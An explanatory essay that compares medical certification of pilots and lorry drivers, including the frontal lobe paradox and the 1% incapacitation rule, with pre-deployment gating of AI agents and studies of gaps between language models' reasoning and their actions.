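# Medical Fitness to Drive and to Fly as a Model for Certifying AI Agents

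## How doctors decide who may drive or fly, and what gating an AI agent means

Medical fitness to drive or fly is a judgement that a person's health does not make driving or flying too dangerous. Governments ask for this judgement separately from any test of skill, and they set stricter standards for people who fly passengers or drive heavy vehicles for a living. A doctor examines the applicant, and a licensing authority sets the standard the applicant must meet. The hard cases are people who seem well in the consulting room but might have a seizure next month, or who talk sensibly but drive badly.

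Developers of AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have to decide which agents to release, to whom, and with access to what. Like doctors assessing fitness to drive or fly, they judge future behaviour from a limited examination. Few writers have compared the two practices directly, and the medical one is much older.

### The licence and the certificate

A professional pilot or lorry driver needs two permissions, one based on whether they have the skill to do the job and the other on whether their physical or mental health is likely to fail while they are doing it. A pilot's medical certificate covers health, not flying skill. In *What is a medical certificate?*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes it as official proof that the pilot is physically fit.

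On the skill side, new British lorry drivers take the five tests of the Driver Certificate of Professional Competence and then 35 hours of training every five years, according to the government's guide *Getting qualified*. A companion page, *Become a qualified heavy goods vehicle (HGV) or bus driver*, describes the road test, which is one of the five. The candidate drives for an hour while an examiner checks their use of mirrors and signals, their speed and their response to hazards. They can make up to twelve driving faults and still pass, provided that none is serious or dangerous.

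An hour-long driving test can show an examiner whether someone uses the mirrors, but it reveals almost nothing about whether they will black out in the coming year, because people who have blackouts drive perfectly well nearly all the time. This is why a second, medical permission is needed.

The two overlap in places. When an illness may have impaired someone's driving, the authority can ask for a driving assessment. DVLA's *Cognitive impairment* (2025), a form for drivers with memory problems, describes this assessment as both clinical and practical. It takes place in a car and looks much like a driving test, but *Supporting Safe Driving for Clients Living with Dementia*, from Driving Mobility, the network of centres that carry out these assessments, tells clients that it is different from a test. Both involve watching a person drive, but the assessor is checking how the illness has affected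 a skill the person once had.

### A pilot and a lorry driver

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (UK CAA) requires anyone with a commercial or airline transport licence to hold a Class 1 medical certificate, according to its *Aeromedical certification overview*. Class 2 covers most private flying and Class 3 covers air traffic controllers. A lighter certificate is available for light aircraft, and some private pilots may declare themselves fit. The American classes have similar names but cover different groups. Savul's *Federal Aviation Administration* explains that first class is for airline transport pilots, second class for other commercial pilots and third class for private pilots.

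The pilot's first examination takes place at an aeromedical centre. Later ones can be with an aeromedical examiner, a doctor whom the UK CAA trains and certifies but does not employ. The examiner takes a full medical history, examines the pilot and usually decides whether the pilot is fit to fly, sometimes during the appointment. For certain conditions, the examiner must leave the decision to a medical assessor, a doctor at the UK CAA who specialises in aviation medicine.

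Suppose our pilot's distance vision weakens at forty-five. The examiner can handle this alone by adding a limitation that makes the certificate valid only with corrective lenses. At fifty, the pilot has a small heart attack. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules in *MED.A.001 Competent authority*, pilots must stop flying as soon as they know of a loss of fitness that might make them unsafe. After a hospital stay, they must also get aeromedical advice before they fly again. The UK CAA's *Decrease in medical fitness* keeps the same duty to stop in British law. The pilot is now temporarily unfit.

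Some months later, with good test results, the medical assessor might find the pilot safe to fly in a crew of two but not alone. The certificate would then carry the words "valid only as or with qualified co-pilot". Under UK CAA's *Medical Certification Limitations Table* (2026), the examiner may add or remove the limitation about lenses, but only the UK CAA may add or remove the one about the co-pilot. The examiner can carry the co-pilot limitation over from one medical to the next. Under EASA's *MED.B.001 Limitations to medical certificates*, the legal test for any limitation is that the applicant falls short of the full standard but is not likely to endanger the flight. If the assessor cannot establish the second condition, the pilot is unfit and may ask for a review.

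*Unfit Assessments of Class 1 Medical Certificate Holders* (Cairns, 2021) compared 99,406 fit assessments with 7,925 unfit ones from 2016 to 2019, all of working pilots who already held a Class 1 certificate. About one assessment in fourteen was unfit. The study counted assessments rather than people, and included those made between routine medicals, when a pilot who has just been ill is most likely to be assessed. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of pilots lose their careers.

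The arrangement for lorry drivers is different. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) licenses drivers in Great Britain, and its *General information* divides them into Group 1, for cars and motorcycles, and Group 2, for large lorries and buses. The medical standards for Group 2 are mostly much stricter because the vehicles are heavier and their drivers spend longer at the wheel. A new lorry driver takes a form called the D4 to a doctor, who measures eyesight, asks about past illness, examines the driver and signs the form. Under DVLA's *D4 medical examination report for a Group 2, lorry or bus licence* (2026), almost any registered doctor can complete the form, and an optician can complete the part about eyesight.

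DVLA, rather than that doctor, decides whether to grant the licence. Once it has the form, it may write to the driver's own doctors, send the driver to a doctor of its choosing or ask for a driving assessment. The decision therefore comes from an office that has never met the driver, whereas a pilot usually gets a decision from the person who examined them. The standards DVLA applies come partly from legislation and partly from six panels of outside specialists, which its *Assessing fitness to drive* describes.

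The possible outcomes for drivers are roughly the same as for pilots. A lorry driver who starts insulin for diabetes can be fit with conditions, which include a blood sugar check just before driving and at least every two hours on the road, and a yearly assessment by a hospital consultant. A driver who has a stroke is temporarily unfit. According to DVLA's *Neurological disorders*, they lose the lorry licence for a year and may get it back if no lasting damage affects their driving and no other significant risk remains. Some diagnoses bar a driver permanently. DVLA sends the driver a letter giving the medical reason and any date from which they may reapply. *What DVLA will decide* states that drivers in England and Wales have six months to appeal to a magistrates' court.

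Between examinations, both systems rely on drivers and pilots to report their own medical conditions, although they have the most to lose by doing so. Drivers must report a condition that might affect their driving. *Medical conditions, disabilities and driving* gives the fine for failing to report as up to £1,000, which is small compared with the livelihood a driver could lose by reporting.

### Failing suddenly and failing steadily

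European examiners must find a pilot unfit if a condition reduces the pilot's abilities enough to interfere with safe flying, or if it makes the pilot likely to become "suddenly unable" to fly. The DVLA similarly separates drivers at risk of a sudden disabling event from drivers who cannot control the vehicle for some other reason.

Episodic risk is the chance that someone who usually performs normally will fail suddenly within a stated period. Epilepsy is the clearest example. Persistent impairment is a lasting loss of ability that is present whenever the person is tested, as in dementia.

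A person with epilepsy will probably drive well on the day of any test, so the useful evidence is how long it has been since their last seizure and how often people with a similar record have another. Dementia also affects a person during the test, so an assessor may be able to see the problem by watching them drive.

Under the DVLA's rules for epilepsy, a car driver must go a year without a seizure, with some exceptions for harmless patterns, such as seizures that only happen during sleep. A lorry driver must go ten years without a seizure and without medication. Waiting periods like these are based on a numerical limit on yearly risk, which is ten times stricter for lorries than for cars.

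DVLA's *Psychiatric disorders* bases its dementia rules for car drivers on what the person can still do. Someone in the early stages who keeps enough skill, and whose illness is advancing slowly, may hold a car licence with a yearly review and perhaps a driving assessment. DVLA acknowledges that driving ability is hard to assess in people with dementia. For lorry drivers, the diagnosis alone ends the licence, so the same person can be fit to drive a car but unfit to drive a lorry.

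An illness can cause both lasting impairment and a risk of sudden incapacitation. New Zealand's aviation regulator, in *Medical Incapacitation*, gives the example of a stroke, which can permanently change a pilot's behaviour and also raises the risk of another stroke. British law calls conditions that may become disqualifying later "prospective disabilities", and DVLA's *Appendices* explains that a condition can qualify by being progressive or intermittent. In either case, the driver gets a licence for at most five years, followed by another medical review.

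The FAA also separates incapacitation, when a pilot can perform no flight duties, from impairment, when the pilot can still perform some. Woodruff, Thatcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, uses one broad definition for both. The FAA's distinction concerns how much ability remains during an event, while the distinction between episodic and persistent loss concerns when the loss shows itself. Timing matters more when designing an examination because it determines whether examining the applicant today can reveal the problem.

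### AI agents and their gates

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's email, so it can carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent asked to sort out a disputed invoice may search the accounts, open the contract, correct the entry and write to the customer. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish.

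Runs differ even when the task does not. There is usually some randomness in how a model produces its output, and the files and web pages that an agent meets change from day to day. An agent might handle the invoice properly ninety-nine times and delete the wrong records on the hundredth. (The numbers are invented; the pattern is familiar to anyone who has used these systems much.)

Deployment gating means releasing an agent, or giving it access to certain tools and tasks, only if it passes stated checks. Most of the checks come from the developer. Before a release, staff test whether the model could help someone do harm, such as breaking into a computer network. They also test how it behaves when working on its own, including whether it stays within its permissions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that sets out in advance which safeguards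 each level of capability requires. The companies write these rules themselves, and all three have revised them.

Access can also come in stages. A developer may let its own staff use a model first, then a few outside testers or chosen customers, then everyone, and may withhold particular tools along the way. The business that buys the agent can add its own gates, such as letting the agent read a database for a month before it can write to it, or having a person approve every payment.

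The law adds some oversight, but less than pilots face. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can evaluate a model and restrict its sale. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release, but only by agreement with the developers, and it cannot forbid a release. For the most part, then, the company that develops a model also sets the standard, tests the model and decides whether it passes, as if an airline certified its own pilots as medically fit under its own rules.

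AI testing also lacks the medical system's clean split between skill and fitness. A score on hard programming tasks resembles the lorry driver's road test because it shows what the agent can do. Even a high score does not show how often the agent will do something disastrous in ordinary use, which is closer to what a doctor assesses. This comparison is an inference, since aviation doctors did not have software in mind and AI developers did not build their tests around the split.

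Some medical practices may improve these gates, while others may mislead the people who rely on them. Ten years without a seizure is good evidence partly because the driver still has the same brain, whereas a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight, leaving a spotless record that describes the old model. On the other hand, a developer can run an agent through many kinds of task ten thousand times each before certification, which no doctor can do with a pilot and a flight.

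## People and AI agents that explain the right action and do something else

Some people with frontal lobe damage can describe a sensible plan and then fail to carry it out. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox or the knowing-doing dissociation. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes patients who do well in interviews and tests but have marked difficulties in everyday life. These patients can move normally and understand what the task requires, so their failure must have another cause.

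A doctor assessing fitness to drive could easily meet a patient who explains the right action and does something else. Strokes, infections, blows to the head and some dementias can all cause this, according to the British Psychological Society's *Parliament and the 'Frontal Lobe Paradox'* (2018), and many of these patients keep their language skills. They might give a perfect answer when asked what they would do if a lorry pulled out in front of them.

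### The accountant who kept his IQ

The case that writers on the subject cite most readily is that of an accountant known as EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. He had a large tumour at the front of the brain, and the operation to remove it damaged both frontal lobes, in the area above the eyes and near the midline. Before surgery he was happily married with two children and was a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*

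Afterwards he was divorced twice in two years, drifted from job to job and went bankrupt in a risky venture with a partner of doubtful reputation. *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, which retells the case, adds that choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. Yet his IQ stayed above 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people. He also scored well on tests of executive function, the abilities people use to plan, start, stop and switch between actions. A doctor who saw only these scores would have had little reason to worry about him.

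Saver and Damasio reported another patient with damage in the same region. According to *Changes in Cognition and Decision Making Capacity Following Brain Tumour Resection*, the patient had the relevant knowledge, considered the consequences of a decision and could predict the likely outcome, but had trouble choosing an option or carrying it out.

Such patients may sincerely believe what they tell the doctor, even when they wrongly insist that they cook and take their tablets without help. The British Psychological Society rejects the view that they are lying, because the injury has damaged the parts of the brain that people use to monitor themselves. Their case therefore differs from that of a pilot who knowingly hides a blackout.

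They can already explain the rule, so more teaching may achieve little. *The frontal lobe paradox field guide* (Marram, 2026), a clinical neuropsychologist's self-published handbook, advises families to start a task with the patient instead of repeating the instructions.

EVR's impairment was persistent, unlike the sudden incapacity of an epileptic seizure, and it was presumably present while he scored well in the clinic. An examiner may therefore miss even a lasting impairment if the examination doesn't test the ability that the patient has lost.

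### Why an interview can miss the problem

One explanation is that the interview supplies the structure the patient lacks. The neurologist Marsel Mesulam suggested in 1986 that the office setting might suppress some of the patients' behaviour in this way. The doctor decides what the task is and when it starts and ends, and brings the patient back to the point if they wander off it, all of which the patient has to do alone at home.

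Marram describes how this happens after a brain injury. On a hospital ward, staff start most activities and give regular cues, so the patient looks independent. At home the cues stop, and the patient may miss appointments or not take their medication. Hospital staff remember a capable person while the community team sees someone at risk, and each thinks the other has misjudged the case.

Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) questioned whether the office was to blame. From a series of cases and a review, they concluded that the standard tests miss several abilities that depend on the front of the brain and that people need every day, such as remembering to do something later, juggling several tasks, and working out what other people are thinking.

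The two views lead to different remedies. If the setting hides the problem, the assessor has to watch the patient in a kitchen or a car. Burgess and colleagues thought that better tests, designed partly from observations of patients outside the clinic, could in principle be given inside it. The views are compatible up to a point, because a test that makes the patient manage several errands at once also removes some of the setting's structure.

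The other main explanation is that insight itself is damaged. People who can't see their own difficulties will not report them or allow for them when planning. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026) report in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* that 30 to 50 per cent of patients have impaired self-awareness after moderate to severe brain injury. That figure covers poor self-awareness in general, not just patients who interview well and then fail at home.

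*Clinical assessment of decision-making capacity in acquired brain injury with personality change* (Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues, 2015) found, in long interviews with six patients, that insight can also come and go with the situation. The patients often spoke perceptively about themselves. One man of thirty, injured in a road accident, told the interviewer that he now lost his temper in minutes and found it hard to stick to decisions. In hospital, he had asked every day to go home, because he could walk and talk and felt fine. Once he was home and stuck in bed, he realised how ill he was. He explained that people looking in from outside can see such things, but "on the inside you can't see it".

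The same man scored "very superior" on one test of executive function and "impaired" on another. His score for insight into his own behaviour was the worst among the six patients.

Owen and colleagues therefore separate awareness in hindsight from awareness at the moment of decision. Only awareness at the moment of decision can help someone decide well, but a patient may show hindsight so convincingly that an interviewer mistakes it for that awareness. The team argue that a skilled interviewer can still assess awareness at the moment of decision, for instance by going back over decisions the patient has made, and they checked what patients told them against other sources. The study covered six patients, chosen because they had histories of poor decisions, so it can show that the distinction is real but not how often other doctors would spot it.

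In the UK, a local authority social worker often judges whether a person with a brain injury is able to refuse care, and the British Psychological Society reports that these judgements tend to rest on a short face-to-face interview. A patient who speaks fluently may persuade the social worker that they don't need help when they badly need it. The society's neuropsychologists asked for these assessments to include evidence from occupational therapists and relatives about how the person copes with important tasks. Elkana (2024), in *Navigating the "frontal lobe paradox"*, similarly proposes that neuropsychologists add real-life tasks to their usual tests.

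### A small literature that cites itself

All this is plausible, and many clinicians say they have seen it, but there is surprisingly little published evidence. Newstead and colleagues searched five databases and two search engines in the summer of 2021, using six phrases, including "frontal lobe paradox" and "knowing doing dissociation". They screened 20,537 results by title and abstract, read 52 documents in full and kept 28.

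Of those 28 documents, 22 were academic texts, half of them well over thirty years old. The documents included seven case studies, six from before 2000, and none of the seven used the name "frontal lobe paradox" or any of its variants. The only academic texts that did were the books that coined the terms and two position papers, which argue for a view without presenting new data.

Newstead and colleagues then traced much of the recent discussion back to one position paper, which Melanie George and Sam Gilbert published in 2018 to warn professionals who assess mental capacity. Three of the four news articles whose sources they checked drew on it, and a briefing for members of Parliament cited nothing else on the subject. George and Gilbert had cited an earlier position paper, which cited another by its own authors. The citations ended at a handful of old case reports, including EVR's.

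George and Gilbert's paper had also reached front-line staff. Barnet Council's *7 Minute Briefing Executive Capacity* (2021) quotes it on the "disastrous consequences" of ignoring the paradox. Marram's guide, five years later, still credits the paper as its inspiration. Elkana's article lists the review by Newstead and colleagues among its references for the phenomenon, although that review had complained about circular citation.

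The review also has weaknesses. One person did most of the screening, and the team did not grade the quality of what they found. They searched for particular names for the problem, so they could have missed research that used another name. They said they did not doubt that standard tests miss some of the effects of frontal damage, but they worried that governments might change the law based on opinion pieces.

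In *Frontal Regions and Executive Function Testing*, Basso, Bosio and colleagues (2025) gave 28 brain-injured patients a battery of tests with 25 measures of executive function, and they question whether such tests identify frontal damage in particular. If they are right, "frontal lobe paradox" may be a poor name for a real difficulty. Marram lists a similar open question, which is whether the fault lies in the patient or in the way clinicians test.

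Nobody can estimate from seven case studies how many fluent patients are unsafe drivers, partly because doctors write up the most striking patients. Newstead and colleagues suggested surveying neuropsychologists to find out how common the paradox is. But one well-documented case like EVR's is enough to show that a person can pass the tests and still be unable to run their life.

### Language models that work out the right move

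AI researchers have borrowed the phrase "knowing-doing gap" for language models, which most AI agents run on. Their experiments have an advantage over the clinical cases, because a researcher can give the same model thousands of decisions and count how often its action contradicts its reasoning.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a simple gambling game. The player has fifty turns to collect as much as possible by pressing buttons, each with a different average payout that the player doesn't know. Pressing the best button found so far earns a steady income, but an untried button may pay more.

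A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) deals with this by scoring each button as its average payout so far plus a bonus, which is larger the less often the player has pressed that button. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

The team had Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, play 64 games and told it to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. The researchers counted its reasoning as correct when its working identified the button that truly had the highest score, which happened 87 per cent of the time. When the reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it chose the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, which the researchers call the greedy choice.

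This is a clear gap between knowing and doing, since the model had the answer in its own working. The gap is also narrow, because nearly three-quarters of the mistakes were failures to try new buttons. When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it came close to matching UCB. They also trained smaller Gemma2 models by rewarding them for the results of their choices, and these models then explored more and lost less.

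In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal workings as well as its output. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, on a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step and made 3,194 decisions over 200 attempts.

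The researchers trained small classifiers to read the model's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its internal activity. They then inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value being in each position. These two estimates let them calculate the expected value of any move, given what the model appeared to believe. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available move minus that of the move the model made. A gap of zero means that the model made the best move given its apparent beliefs and values. If going up were worth 2.0 and the model went left, worth 1.5, the gap would be 0.5.

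The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model answer at once and 0.268 when they let it reason first. With reasoning, the classifiers became worse at identifying the model's position, so the improvement did not seem to come from a more accurate representation of the grid.

Some of the measured gap may reflect a poor estimate of what the model preferred. The value estimates predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves in unfamiliar positions before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, while random guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. The researchers also fitted the estimates separately for the two conditions, which makes the size of the drop harder to interpret than its direction.

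Other results from the same experiment don't depend on those estimates. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, made it choose a move and asked it simple questions about the grid. Its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six of its answers about the grid stayed correct. The researchers also examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. Each time, when asked, it correctly said that direction was blocked.

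Okcu and colleagues point out that they asked the model such questions separately from the original decision, so it may have drawn on information it had not used when it moved. Owen's patient is comparable. He could explain his mistake about going home when asked later, but the knowledge had played no part in the decision. In both cases, a correct answer afterwards is weak evidence about what guided the action.

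The model's reasoning did affect its choices. When the researchers gave it reasoning taken from a different decision, it mostly switched to the move that went with that reasoning. Adding one sentence in favour of its second-choice move often changed its decision. But its preference usually settled about halfway through the reasoning, and almost always before the decision appeared in the text, so someone reading along would learn of the choice late.

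In both of these experiments the model had to act, if only in a toy world. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) studied advice instead in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. They collected 4,941 scenarios in which a person asks for guidance. For each one, a model marked which of ten broad values, such as security, tradition and achievement, its advice should encourage or discourage. The model then wrote the advice twice, once immediately and once after reasoning in four steps, and another AI model judged which values the advice supported.

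The researchers scored the match between the marked values and the advice on a scale from 0 to 1, where random marking would get about 0.3. On a shared set of 500 scenarios, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.453 without reasoning and 0.415 with it. Two small open models also scored lower with reasoning, while Gemini-3-Flash, a newer Google model, improved from 0.477 to 0.498. "Pseudo-deliberation" in the title means that a model reasons in terms of its stated values and then gives advice that departs from them.

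That gap is looser, because the "action" was a piece of writing and the scoring treated the advice as neutral about any value it left out, though even a sensible adviser leaves out a lot. The judging model also agreed only moderately well with human readers. Even so, one result is relevant to checking agents. Having AI models correct GPT-4o's finished advice raised the match from 0.451 to as much as 0.577, while correcting its reasoning barely changed it. The same kind of AI judge guided the corrections and scored the result, which makes the method look better, but human readers who didn't know which version was which also tended to prefer the corrected advice.

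Reasoning narrowed the gap between words and conduct in the grid but widened it for three of the four models that gave advice. The experiments measured different things, and they don't show that more reasoning generally makes a model's conduct match its words.

They also reveal little about how large the gap is in the agents that companies sell today. Gemma2 27B and gpt-oss-20b are small by current standards, and the tests used a row of buttons and a nine-by-nine grid, which are not much like a company's accounts. The pattern of failure can also change with the size of the model. In another of Schmied's tests, the smallest Gemma2 model chose the most frequently seen action 96 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the largest. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models but called for this to be checked. Measuring the gap in a current agent would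 require repeating the comparison on the kind of work that agent is meant to do.

### What the resemblance supports

The patients and the models together undermine the inference that a person or agent who explains a rule correctly will follow it. The clinical evidence is thin, but that matters less here than it first seems, because a few clear counterexamples are enough. A licensing doctor should not clear a driver with a frontal injury just because the driver converses well. By the same logic, a developer should not give an agent access to payments just because it answers questions about payment rules well, although neither group of researchers makes this inference.

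The interview still has some use, because a bad answer can count heavily against an applicant even if a good one counts only a little in their favour. A driver who can't say what a red light means shouldn't be driving, and an agent that gets the payment rules wrong isn't ready to make payments.

This evidence doesn't show that patients and models fail for the same reason. EVR lost tissue in one part of his brain but kept his language. An agent's explanation and action are both text produced by the same network, one for a person to read and the other for a tool to execute, with no obvious counterpart to a damaged region beside a healthy one. Schmied and colleagues suspect that at least some of the bad habits they saw came from training on existing text. Okcu and colleagues warn readers not to take words like "belief" and "preference" as evidence of human-like thought. The experiments also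 don't show models hiding their intentions, which is a separate problem that needs different tests.

The idea of damaged insight is therefore hard to apply to language models. It assumes that the patient once monitored their own behaviour well and then lost the ability, and nobody has shown that a language model ever had it.

The explanation about structure is easier to apply to AI agents, because it mostly concerns the examination. An agent asked "Should you pay an invoice that is higher than the contract price?" learns from the question what to look for. In real work, it has to notice the discrepancy for itself, perhaps in the thirtieth of forty invoices, while a supplier is demanding payment by noon. A tester could ask the question first, then hide such an invoice in the pile and run the task many times with a checklist and many times without one. If the agent answers correctly but catches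 the invoice only when it has the checklist, then the question had helped it by identifying the discrepancy.

Burgess's objection applies here as well. The tester can use simulated accounts instead of a real company's, provided the task makes the agent notice, remember and switch between jobs as the real one would. If the checklist closes the gap between what the agent explains and what it does, as trying every button nearly did for Gemma2, it is a useful safeguard. The good result then applies only to the agent with its checklist, so a customer who removes the checklist is using an untested system.

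## How much risk of sudden incapacity is accepted in pilots and drivers

No medical examination can rule out a seizure or heart attack in the coming year, so licensing authorities have to set a risk threshold, the highest probability of sudden incapacity in a stated period at which a person may still fly or drive. The best-known threshold for airline pilots is 1 per cent a year. For car drivers, the threshold is 20 per cent a year in Great Britain and 22 per cent in Canada.

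Canadian heart specialists accept about a one-in-five chance that some drivers will black out within the year. They reached that figure by much the same kind of arithmetic that produced the 1 per cent limit for pilots, and it is simple enough to check.

### From one crash in a billion hours to 1 per cent a year

Early aviation doctors tried to exclude anyone with an identifiable medical risk. According to *Assessing aeromedical risk* (Gray, Bron and colleagues, 2019), this ruled out so many experienced aircrew that the authorities began to make exceptions. Boards of specialists often set the terms of these exceptions, relying on their own clinical experience.

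In 1973, aeronautical engineers accepted one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours. Ian Anderson, a British physician who became Canada's director of civil aviation medicine, argued that year that doctors should aim for something close to that rate. In 1984, at the first UK workshop on aviation cardiology, Tunstall-Pedoe turned the idea into what became the "1% rule".

The workshop started with a target of one fatal accident in 10 million hours, about half the accident rate of commercial airlines at the time. It allowed crew failures to cause at most a tenth of these accidents, and medical incapacity to cause at most a tenth of the crew's share. Pilots' illnesses could therefore cause no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours. The workshop chose both fractions, and different ones would have produced a different rule.

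*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) medical manual, gives the steps for working out what yearly risk of incapacitation in one pilot fits this budget.

1. A year has 8,760 hours, which the doctors rounded up to 10,000. A 1 per cent chance of incapacity in 10,000 hours is one event in a million hours.
2. A typical flight lasted an hour, and only the first and last three minutes were critical, when the aircraft is near the ground. If incapacity strikes at random, a tenth of the cases in the air will fall in those six minutes. For the other 54 minutes, the doctors assumed that the second pilot would always cope.
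3. In the critical six minutes, the second pilot fails to take over about once in 100 times, and the aircraft crashes.

Multiplying the three gives the target:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A pilot with a yearly risk of exactly 1 per cent uses up all the risk allowed for medical causes. The first step of the calculation counts every hour of the year, including those the pilot spends asleep or on holiday, because an illness can occur in any of them. The target is a rate per hour flown, so a pilot who flies 900 hours a year has the same limit as one who flies 90.

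The calculation covers one pilot at a time. If both pilots on a one-hour flight are at the limit, the chance that one of them will collapse is two in a million, twice the accepted risk. Most crews will be well below that, because the 1 per cent limit is a maximum for pilots with a known medical problem, not an average for all pilots.

### What the second pilot is worth

The second and third steps both depend on having another pilot in the cockpit. Together they make a pilot's collapse in flight a thousand times less dangerous, so the rule depends mostly on the second pilot.

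The estimate of how often the second pilot fails comes from a single study. In 1984 Chapman, the medical director of a major British airline, reported on more than 1,300 incapacitations staged during routine simulator checks. One pilot would quietly stop functioning at a critical moment, and the other had to notice and take over. In 500 cases Chapman's team added another major failure. In the other 800 the incapacitation was the only problem, and the second pilot crashed the simulator about once in 400.

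ICAO's doctors raised the simulator rate of one crash in 400 attempts to 1 in 100, because crews in a simulator can expect something to go wrong. The simulator rate rests on only about two crashes in 800 attempts, so a true rate as high as 1 in 110 would still be statistically compatible with the result. Most of the increase is therefore needed to cover the uncertainty of a small count, which leaves little to cover the difference between a simulator check and an ordinary evening flight with a tired crew.

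Real flights provide some support. Five pilots died in the cockpit on scheduled US airlines between 1993 and 1998, all of heart or circulatory disease, and none of the deaths led to damage or an operational incident. But five cases are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one several times higher.

Without the second pilot, the same budget would allow a yearly risk of only 1 in 100,000, and no doctor could show that an applicant's risk was that low. ICAO accepts that the 1 per cent rule cannot apply to a pilot who carries passengers without a second pilot, but some countries use 1 per cent for private pilots who fly solo. By the rule's logic, a solo pilot at that limit would crash for medical reasons once in a million hours, a thousand times the rate the airline budget allows. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* defends this as pragmatic, because countries demand less safety of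 private flying than of airlines.

The aviation industry is considering long flights on which one pilot would sleep during the cruise while the other flew. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) warns that this would require a new way of assessing medical risk. The old calculation treats a collapse in the cruise as harmless because a second pilot is awake. Sensors that could detect incapacity and raise the alarm in place of a second pilot are either unavailable or not reliable enough.

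### Reworking the sum for modern flights

In *Refreshing the "1% Rule" as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level* (2023), published nearly forty years after the workshop, FAA researchers Greenhaw and Tvaryanas broke the rule into eight statements and checked each against current data.

Flights had become longer, averaging two hours instead of one, and aircraft spent only 3 per cent of their time below 1,500 feet, compared with 10 per cent in the original. The researchers also corrected the rounding, which raised the rate of incapacity slightly, to 1.17 events in a million hours. With the old failure rate of 1 in 100 for the second pilot, a pilot at the 1 per cent limit would then cause about 3.5 fatal accidents in 10 billion hours, roughly a third of the original budget.

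They tried three failure rates for the second pilot: the traditional 1 in 100, the 1 in 400 from the simulator, and a compromise of 1 in 200 that a 2004 paper had suggested. They then graded each result under the FAA's general policy on safety risk. The FAA can accept a low risk without active management. It can accept a medium risk as it stands, but has to track and monitor it. A high risk needs measures to reduce it, and only the head of the FAA's aviation safety organisation can accept it.

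| How often the second pilot fails | 1% yearly limit | 2% yearly limit | 5% yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 (medium) | 7.0 (medium) | 17.6 (high) |
| 1 in 200 | 1.8 (medium) | 3.5 (medium) | 8.8 (medium) |
| 1 in 400 | 0.9 (low) | 1.8 (medium) | 4.4 (medium) |

*Fatal accidents per 10 billion flight hours, with the risk level in brackets, from Greenhaw and Tvaryanas.*

A limit of 2 per cent gets the same grade in every row, but the grade for 5 per cent depends on how often the FAA assumes the second pilot fails. The old target of one accident in a billion hours, where the high grade begins, would allow a yearly risk of about 2.8 per cent if the second pilot fails once in 100 times, 5.7 per cent if once in 200, and 11.4 per cent if once in 400. The acceptable limit can therefore vary fourfold with the second pilot's failure rate, which researchers last measured in a simulator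 in the 1980s.

Greenhaw and Tvaryanas identified the two assumptions about the second pilot as the weakest in the rule. One is the second pilot's failure rate, and the other is that a lone pilot can finish the non-critical part of a flight at negligible risk. They suggested repeating the simulator study with the industry and checking how well airlines prepare crews to recognise a colleague's incapacity.

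Real flights would be a better source of data, but the FAA acknowledged in a project record, *Pilot Medical Incapacitation Event Data Pathways for Safety Assurance*, that it had no systematic way of tracking pilot incapacitation.

### Which countries use which limit

ICAO's preferred threshold is 1 per cent. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities based their medical assessments on it, and their successor, EASA, accepts it in its guidelines. *Return to flying after coronary artery disease* describes how doctors in Malaysia have used it to decide whether pilots with coronary disease can return to work.

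Canada is more lenient. Its transport ministry, Transport Canada, allows a yearly risk of 2 per cent for every class of medical certificate and 5 per cent for a pilot who flies with a certified safety copilot. In the FAA researchers' table, the 5 per cent limit counts as high risk if the second pilot fails once in 100 times and medium risk otherwise, but their figures are for airline flights.

The United States had no official number for acceptable risk when Greenhaw and Tvaryanas presented their work in June 2023, and the FAA does not appear to have adopted one since. That September, *Assessing Pilot Aeromedical Risk Using Commercial Healthcare Data* (Slater, Bradbury and colleagues, 2023) described the FAA's medical office as responsible for keeping pilots' risk "below a target risk threshold". The FAA still bars pilots with some conditions, and in practice its decisions broadly match international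 standards.

Armed forces vary the limit by job. Gray and colleagues suggest capping the risk of a heart attack or similar suddenly disabling event at 0.5 per cent a year for pilots, 1 per cent if another qualified pilot is on board, and perhaps 2 per cent for cabin crew. The higher figure for cabin crew is reasonable because a flight attendant who fainted during the landing would affect few passengers.

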